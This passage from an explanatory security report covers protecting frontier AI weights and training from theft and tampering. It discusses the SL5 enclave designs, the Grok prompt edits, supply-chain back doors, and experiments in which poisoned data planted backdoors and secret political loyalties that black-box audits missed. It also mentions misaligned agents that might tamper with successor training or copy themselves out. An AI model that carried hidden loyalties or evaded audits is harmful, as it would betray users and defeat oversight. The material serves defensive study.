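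Under that assumption, outgoing data would have to be capped at about 32 kilobits a second for a copy compressed eightfold to take a full year to leave. Uncompressed English takes roughly 6 bytes a word, so the cap would allow about 660 words a second. If the model writes 50 words a second for each person, that is enough for about thirteen people at once, which could be workable for a small research team but not for a public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the huge number of calls that users expect to make as the attacker's main advantage.

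A company can make a cap on outgoing data easier to work with by shrinking the answers it sends. Text compresses better than weights do, so the company can compress answers before they leave and set a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the boundary, which then writes the full text. It is still unclear how much quality users would lose in practice.

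The cap must also apply to the total across every exit. With ten exits each limited to 1 megabit a second, a thief can copy at 10 megabits a second, which cuts the 93 days to about nine. If the company keeps the same model at two sites, the thief can take half from each. A back door might provide a hidden connection such as a forgotten maintenance link, and one such link at 10 gigabits a second brings the time back to 13 minutes, however strict the other limits are.

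A person could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. RAND's security levels therefore combine limits on outgoing data with searches for unauthorised devices and, at SL4, a ban on devices near the storage. If the data limit is a software setting, an intruder with administrator access may be able to raise it, so SL4 requires hardware to enforce it.

RAND's experts had a heated argument about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right about different systems, because a cap suits a model used by a few researchers inside a company much better than one with millions of customers.

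### Confidential computing

Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls that computer can then read the decrypted weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by letting only verified hardware decrypt the weights, inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the manufacturer gives each AI chip a secret identity key. When the chip starts, it measures the software that controls it and signs the result with a protected key. A separate system checks the signature and the measurement, a step called attestation, before sending any sensitive data. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip blocks the host computer from its memory before decrypting them. It encrypts any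 results before the host can access them.

With confidential computing, a back door in the host's operating system would reveal only encrypted data. An administrator who can read everything else on the machine would also see only encrypted data. This is a large improvement, and RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

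Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is harmless. If an insider gets a back door into the approved program, the chip will still decrypt the weights for it. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could combine permitted operations that are each safe alone but together leak data. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible solution is for the chip's built-in software to check that operations run in an approved order.

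The chips also have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor. Manufacturers' security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants better protection in 2029 needs to ask its suppliers for it now.

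### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. Version 0.1, a draft from March 2026, focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The group assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

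The draft puts all work on the most sensitive models in a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents do their experiments in the wider isolated network and send requests to the model across the enclave boundary.

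Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The draft treats this limit as the final barrier if every other protection fails, but it assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If they are not, the company must find other controls. An enclave could save capacity by sending out only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. The draft leaves the right size for the limit as an open question.

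Each enclave must sit in one building, and no network may link it directly to another enclave. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. This could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

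The buildings would resemble facilities for classified intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals, no wireless devices, and two authorised people present at all times. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough for this level. It also treats AI models that might try to copy themselves out as an insider threat. It says most of the same defences should help against them, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

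### Why know-how is harder to confine

A company could protect its weights and still lose the knowledge of how it made them. RAND addressed this problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its 2024 report. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Twenty experts contributed through a workshop or in writing.

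Know-how is harder to lock away than a file of weights because it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and many employees need it to do their jobs. Experts at the workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data would not stop such short leaks, since a page of notes with 3,000 characters would pass through the 32-kilobit cap in less than a second.

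The known cases at AI companies fit this pattern. People took, or allegedly took, mostly documents, internal messages and conversations, and none of these cases required moving a terabyte of data.

A thief who steals weights has a working model immediately, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They cite research showing that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an insight is only useful to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal group would usually gain more from the weights, while a rival laboratory might prefer the insights.

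Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At ISL1 and ISL2, the measures mostly resemble good business practice. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions probably hinder research more than securing weights does, because they affect ordinary conversation. A company may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

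### How far companies have got

No public audit shows which level any AI company has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that calls for stronger protection of models used inside companies, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. It adds that Anthropic has reported two controls close to SL4: a list of programs allowed to run, and limits on outgoing data. However, the network enforces those limits, while SL4 requires hardware to enforce them.

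If both estimates are right, companies improved by about one level in a year but still lack full protection against intelligence agencies. Even a rating of SL3 may be too high, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and the same essay describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The incident does not show that the group could have copied the weights, since people can use a model without having access to them.

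It is also uncertain whether SL5 is possible without crippling research. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about the goal itself, with views ranging from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to claiming that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

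Thiergart, who is trying to make SL5 happen, said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that security clearances take too long, and that leading engineers will not move to data centres in the desert. She also listed as an open question whether companies could continue to run models for users at SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals which ignore such drawbacks will lead to more inertia, and recommends starting with the riskiest internal models.

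The draft standard partly addresses these objections by letting experiments continue outside the enclaves and allowing remote offices that meet the same physical rules. The plan seems plausible for a model that a company uses mainly for its own research, which is the main case it is meant to cover. Nobody has yet shown that a leading laboratory could work this way at a competitive speed.

A model that the public uses over the internet is harder to protect. RAND exempted production use from its requirement for complete isolation and called for more research on how to secure it, while the draft standard prohibits all outside connections. A company that wants to sell access to its best model must therefore keep a copy of the weights outside the isolated network, and a thief would target that copy.

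## How could hidden access be used to change a model?

Stealing a large model means getting about a terabyte of data out of the building, but changing it may only require getting a little data in. A few hundred documents in the training data might be enough, or one altered line of code, or one extra sentence in the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent such changes, so the organisation can keep every copy of the weights on its own machines and still lose control of how the model behaves.

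### Where a change can enter

Outsiders can add text to a model's training data without breaking into any system. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning the data at this stage a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text created weaknesses that let users get past the model's safety rules.

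After pretraining, developers use a smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave. Most of these examples are private, so anyone who wants to poison them usually needs insider access. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this data less carefully than web text, because they expect attacks from strangers more than from their own staff.

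Someone who can alter the training code could slow the training down, or replace the program that filters out poisoned documents with a less accurate one. A company can test the filter by planting documents it knows to be bad and checking whether the filter removes them. It can also divide the filtering work among teams so that few insiders understand all of it, although this slows the work and gives those few people more power. AI agents also write training code, and Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developer's, might tamper with the training of its successor. They judged in 2026 that models probably could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

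Anyone who can write to the file that stores a model's weights can change them. Crude edits are easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible in the file, and random noise raises the model's error sharply above the level recorded during training. A more dangerous attacker would train an altered model separately and replace the approved one with it. A reference hash can expose the swap once the model is in service, but not during training, because the weights change at every step.

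The last entry point is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. Changing it requires no training and takes effect immediately. The weights stay the same, so a hash check of them would not detect the change. An attacker could also put the trigger for an existing model backdoor into a new system prompt.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users noticed a new line that made Grok ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. He added that Musk was not involved and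 that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. This is only partly convincing. Publishing the prompt did let outsiders find the line, but by his own account one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. As Newsday (2025) reported, the Grok bot on Musk's social network X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply to a photograph from a dog show. Grok's replies made nearly identical points, which convinced her that somebody had written the answer in and had made it appear more often than intended. If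 she was right, someone more careful could have limited the instruction to questions about South Africa, and it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

VentureBeat reproduced xAI's explanation, which said that the change had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
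- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past review, so it is impossible to tell whether a back door was involved. A hidden way to install prompts without review would have been one. If an administrator had openly held the right to skip review, this was misuse of legitimate access. The difference matters for the remedy, because more reviewers do not help if someone can go around all of them.

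The evidence on whether xAI kept its promise to publish is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing for their frontier systems. (It dates the first Grok incident to February 2024, a year too early.)

But xAI's published history of Grok's prompts had a gap. After Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the published history. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because the company was copying prompts across by hand.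 In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. It seems more likely that the public copy was out of date than that nobody had changed Grok's instructions for almost ten months.

Small edits to a prompt can also do more than their writer expects. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Reviewers therefore need to test a new prompt as well as read it.

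### Sabotage, model backdoors and secret loyalties

The Grok changes were easy to notice once people looked, but other kinds of tampering would be much harder to find. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into systematic bias, basic backdoors (called model backdoors here) and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty has been made to advance the interests of a particular person or group and to hide that it is doing so.

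| Change | Example | When the effect appears | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model becomes slower or less intelligent | Most of the time | Fairly low, because performance tests should show it |
| Systematic bias | A model favours one government in every political answer | Whenever the subject comes up | Fairly low, if evaluators ask often enough |
| Model backdoor | A coding model adds security flaws when it sees signs of a US government project | Only when the trigger is present | High, because testers may never use the trigger |
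| Secret loyalty | A model looks for chances to help one politician in many different situations | Whenever the model judges that it can help | Potentially highest, because the model may actively hide it |

The February change to Grok resembles systematic bias. It favoured two particular people, but it was not a secret loyalty, because anyone could read it in the prompt. Even bias is not entirely simple to test for, since people disagree about which political answers are neutral.

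Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, and company leaders as well as outsiders could plant them. They think a secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is. The same poisoned data that gives today's model a crude habit might give a later one a goal to pursue intelligently. In 2026, they thought models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone. Most of the evidence so far therefore concerns simpler behaviour.

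### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a model backdoor can survive safety training. Training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Researchers have since mostly studied how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor and whether anyone would find it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be safer, since they learn from far more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model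 would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200.

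The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in the later stage of training, where the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model from Meta answer harmful requests. In a separate test, with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

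The result held steady across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which gives developers of larger models good reason to worry. Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. But the largest model Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion would be about 77 times larger, so the experiment does not show whether the result holds at that scale.

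Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a behaviour that requires judgement may take much more data.

### A secret loyalty that audits missed

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported the first experiment with models that researchers had deliberately made loyal to someone, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a specific politician whom they do not name. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted upon, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

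From smallest to largest, the three models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 suitable test conversations. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1% when a different politician stood to gain, so an ordinary user would probably never see anything wrong.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, varying how much information the auditors had. Their static audits used fixed lists of prompts and five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the first words of its answer. The table shows the best result from the five techniques for each model.

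| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2: models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3: also the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: the beneficiary, but not the activating situation | 10% | 17% | 13% |

The level 3 result is perhaps the most worrying. The auditors knew when the loyalty would appear but not whom it served, and they still found nothing. Real auditors would usually know less. They could try every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation, but Lamerton and Roger expect that to take too many resources even for a fairly short list.

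They also tried Petri, a program in which an AI agent audits a model by holding conversations with it. At the three lowest levels, Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones. At a fifth level, where the auditors knew both the beneficiary and the activating situation, Lamerton and Roger checked by hand and found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor comparing the two could easily have mistaken the ordinary model for the loyal one.

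Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones until they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations. They then had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each one was. Of the conversations given the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. Even the most diluted mixture therefore produced one correct warning, which is enough to start an investigation.

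These are very small numbers. A random sample of 100 conversations should contain about twelve poisoned ones at the highest concentration and about three at the lowest, so Haiku probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Each percentage in the table comes from only 30 audit answers, so a technique that scored zero could have a true rate of up to about 11%.

The experiment probably makes audits look somewhat worse than they are. The auditors could talk to the models but couldn't inspect their internals. The loyalty was also narrow and appeared less often in conversations unlike those in the tests, which gave Petri less to find. On the other hand, Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more money and better data could make the behaviour more reliable. All three models were far smaller than a leading company's best, and nobody knows whether a loyalty would be harder or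 easier to detect in a larger model.

The experiment also suggests that a loyalty is harder to plant than gibberish. Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-parameter model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, which it learned perfectly from fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations. An organisation should therefore not assume that 250 documents are enough for every kind of tampering.

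### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better audits may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model passes all the bank's accuracy tests, but the firm secretly sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

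Suppose that honest training produces a classifier *h*, which gives every input the label 1 or −1. The dishonest trainer produces a different classifier, *g*, together with a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input *x* and calculate a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite label:

*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *g* from *h*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

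Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. One applies to any classifier, but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers, not read the model's internals. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that computers use to prove who sent a message. Finding even one input on which *g* and *h* differ would therefore be as hard as forging a signature, which the result assumes nobody can do efficiently.

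The other result holds even if the tester can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The trainer runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with those random numbers, which still look random afterwards. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those that use "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems, which involve lattices for the first kind and hidden patterns in networks or data for the second.

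Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. That seems right for a bank that outsources all its training. But they proved only that some backdoors are undetectable. Their stronger proof does not cover the large language models that AI companies train today, and someone who poisons a few documents has much less control than a firm that runs the entire training process. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable with statistical methods.

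They also considered defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The owner could train the model a little further, but their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The owner could also add random noise to every input, which may spoil the attacker's small adjustments. That works only if the owner knows roughly how large the adjustments are, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest customers.

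### What probes and data inspection can find

Researchers have detected some planted behaviour by examining models' internal activity. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which linear probes, simple programs that learn to recognise patterns in this activity, detected the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It is not known whether the probes would work on a model trained to defeat them. Lamerton and Roger used no internal methods when auditing their loyal models, so they encourage other researchers to try them.

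The broadest test of detection methods comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has known examples for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew.

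Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle. They also found that models sometimes develop on their own flaws that resemble planted backdoors, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A detector that finds one of these flaws could raise a false alarm about an intruder.

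It seems that internal inspection has detected some known backdoors, mostly in smaller models or under favourable conditions, but that nobody has shown it can rule out backdoors in a leading company's largest model. An organisation therefore learns much more from finding a backdoor than from finding none.

The same is true of data inspection, which depends heavily on how much of the data is poisoned. Haiku found a poisoned conversation when about 3% of the data was poisoned. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models was nearly 20,000 times smaller. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have contained no poisoned ones, so a company has to filter all of its pretraining data.

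Even a very good filter misses some poisoned documents. If it catches 99.9% of them and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must supply about 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters and find that the attacker's text would still be only 0.00029% of the training data. They assume that the number of documents needed stays constant at that size, which nobody has tested. They see the calculation as a reason for pessimism, but a filter that forces the attacker to supply a thousand times as many documents seems well worth having. Its main drawback is that it also removes harmless text, which can make the model worse.

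A more basic problem is that poisoned data doesn't have to look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of data. Inspection therefore works well against careless or ordinary poisoning but poorly against the most skilled attackers.

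### What signed records prove

A company that cannot always recognise a harmful change can still try to show that nobody made an unapproved one. It calculates the hash of a file, such as a dataset or a set of weights, and an authorised person signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file is the one the key's owner signed. This should expose a swapped model, as long as the intruder does not have the key and somebody checks the copy in use.

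Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records throughout training. A company would store its datasets where nobody can overwrite them, require several people to approve changes, and log every step that filters or alters the data. It would also note where each document came from and which model wrote any artificial examples. Before a model goes into service, an independent reviewer would check that it matches the approved version.

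A signature does not prove that a file is harmless. If an attacker poisons a public code repository in March and the company signs a dataset containing that code in April, the signature is valid even though the dataset is poisoned. The records also cover only the data that the logging system captures. An intruder with a back door into the training cluster might feed in extra data that never enters the log, and every signed file would still pass its check.

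It is harder to prove that the signed data produced the signed weights. The company could save the model after every training step, but for a one-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, the copies would fill 100,000 terabytes, not counting the other information an investigator would want. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that storage is a major obstacle and that nobody yet has a solution that works at this scale.

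An auditor could instead repeat part of the training and compare the results. At present, two honest runs usually give slightly different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Research on exactly repeatable training might solve this. But a perfect match would not rule out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built from tampered random numbers, because repeating the training with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor. To prevent this, someone other than the trainer has to supply the random numbers, or several parties have to generate them together.

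Signed records are probably most useful after someone discovers a problem. They can help investigators work out when a change was made, who approved it and which later models learned from the same data. They also make it easier to restore a version from before the change. Without them, the company may have to suspect every model it has trained since the intruder could first have gained access.

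## How do back doors arrive through suppliers and contractors?

Signed records cover changes that pass through a company's own systems, but outsiders made much of what those systems run on. *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything a system depends on, including training data, which outsiders can poison, as well as code libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. The company's access checks also depend on this supply chain. If a supplier's technician can log in to a server, in effect so can anyone who tricks, bribes or hacks the technician.

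In August 2025, thieves stole tokens for Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The tokens let one program use another on a customer's behalf, and the thieves used them to copy large volumes of data from those databases. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that they were mainly looking for further credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud accounts. A lapse at one supplier could therefore have given them access to systems that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

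Small risks also add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a facility relies on 300 outside components, each with a one in a thousand chance per year of introducing a back door. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one back door in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26%. Real risks are not independent, because many products contain the same few libraries, and one compromised library can affect many companies at once.

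### A volunteer's library

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most Linux systems include its library, liblzma. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. During 2022 several other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. These accounts may have belonged to the same person or group. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code and publish releases directly.

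In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a back door hidden in two of the project's test files. A compression program needs damaged and odd-looking files for its tests, so nobody expected these to be readable. Jia Tan left the script that extracted the harmful code out of the public repository, where other programmers could review changes, and put it only in the download package that Linux distributors use. When a distributor built liblzma from that package, the script added the harmful code to the library.

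The back door targeted SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. The standard version of SSH does not use liblzma, but several distributors had modified it to work with another part of the system, which loaded the library. This allowed the back door to intercept the identity check, so whoever held one particular private key could run commands on the machine without an account.

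Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software on a development version of Debian Linux when he noticed that SSH logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. The altered versions had reached several test and development editions of Linux, but generally not the stable editions that companies run on their servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

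Jia Tan was an insider only in the XZ project, so a company that used its code could have vetted all its own engineers and still installed the back door. A performance problem exposed the back door, and a more efficient version might have spread much further. But Freund could trace the delay because the code was open to him. An engineer who noticed the same delay in a supplier's closed program would probably have reported a bug and waited.

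### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Someone could have found the XZ back door by inspecting the download package carefully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a worse case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's attack on the compiler has three steps:

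1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the system's login program, it inserts a second password that always works.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of *itself*, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler and deletes both rules from the source.

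The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules and inserts them into each new compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust. He added that an attacker could do the same at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor, where the change would be even harder to find.

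Attackers have used simpler versions of Thompson's attack. In 2015, some developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, from unofficial websites, and these copies added hidden code to the iPhone apps they built. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the copies did not reproduce themselves, and a developer could get rid of the problem by installing the genuine tools.

David Wheeler published a reply to Thompson in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin to check the suspect one. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*, and write *T*(*s*) for the program that *T* produces from *s*. The tester first confirms that *A* reproduces itself exactly from its own source, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*. The tester then compiles the source twice:

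*B* = *T*(*s*)

*C* = *B*(*s*)

If *C* and *A* are identical, bit for bit, then *A* matches its source code.

This works because *B* and a clean *A* are two translations of the same source. Their machine code differs because different compilers produced them, and *B* may be much slower, but they should behave the same way. When both translate *s*, they should therefore produce the same file. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden rules, it will differ from *C*, which came from a line of compilers without them. *T* can be a poor compiler, or even one that has been tampered with in other ways, as long as it lacks a trick that recognises *s* and inserts the same rules.

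Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC. It addresses one important point Thompson raised, because someone who inspects the source can now confirm that the compiler came from it. The method would not detect a back door written openly in *s*, so whoever inspects the source still has to recognize it. The method also requires compilers that produce exactly the same output each time, and the comparison may be wrong if both run on the same tampered processor. Wheeler therefore suggested running the second compiler on different hardware.

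### The small computer inside a server

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory and software, usually has its own network connection, and works even when the main computer is switched off. An administrator can use it to restart the server, see its screen, attach a virtual disk and install a new operating system. A data centre with thousands of machines would struggle without these controllers, because someone would have to walk to each server that failed to start.

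The controller runs beneath the operating system, so the system's access checks do not apply to it and the system's logs may not record what it does. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove an intruder from the controller. Someone who controls it could start the server from their own disk and read any unencrypted data the server stores. Confidential computing should reduce this danger for model weights.

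Many server makers buy the controller's software, MegaRAC, from one supplier, AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium described a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, which received the maximum severity score of 10. The controller let requests skip the login check if they seemed to come from the server it was attached to, and it determined this partly from a line in the request that the sender could write. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could therefore forge that line and create an administrator account without a password.

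An attacker could use that account to install malicious software, restart the server endlessly or damage its built-in software so badly that the server would no longer start. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server built to hold eight of Nvidia's AI chips. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It was the first flaw in a management controller to appear on the list.

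There is no evidence that anyone planted the flaw. It was an accident, not a back door, but a planted maintenance password would have given its owner much the same access. The accident was arguably worse in one respect, because anyone who read about the flaw could try to use it, while a planted password works only for people who know it. An intruder could also have used the flaw to create a hidden account, which would be a back door and might survive the repair. A security team needs to limit what the controller can reach whether a flaw is planted or accidental, so disputes about whether governments have put back doors into chips matter less to the team than they may seem to.

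The usual safeguard is to put all management controllers on a separate network that has no internet connection and is open to only a few administrators. The facility must also install security fixes, but it has to wait for its suppliers to provide them. After AMI wrote its fix, each server maker had to adapt it to its own machines before data centres could install it.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

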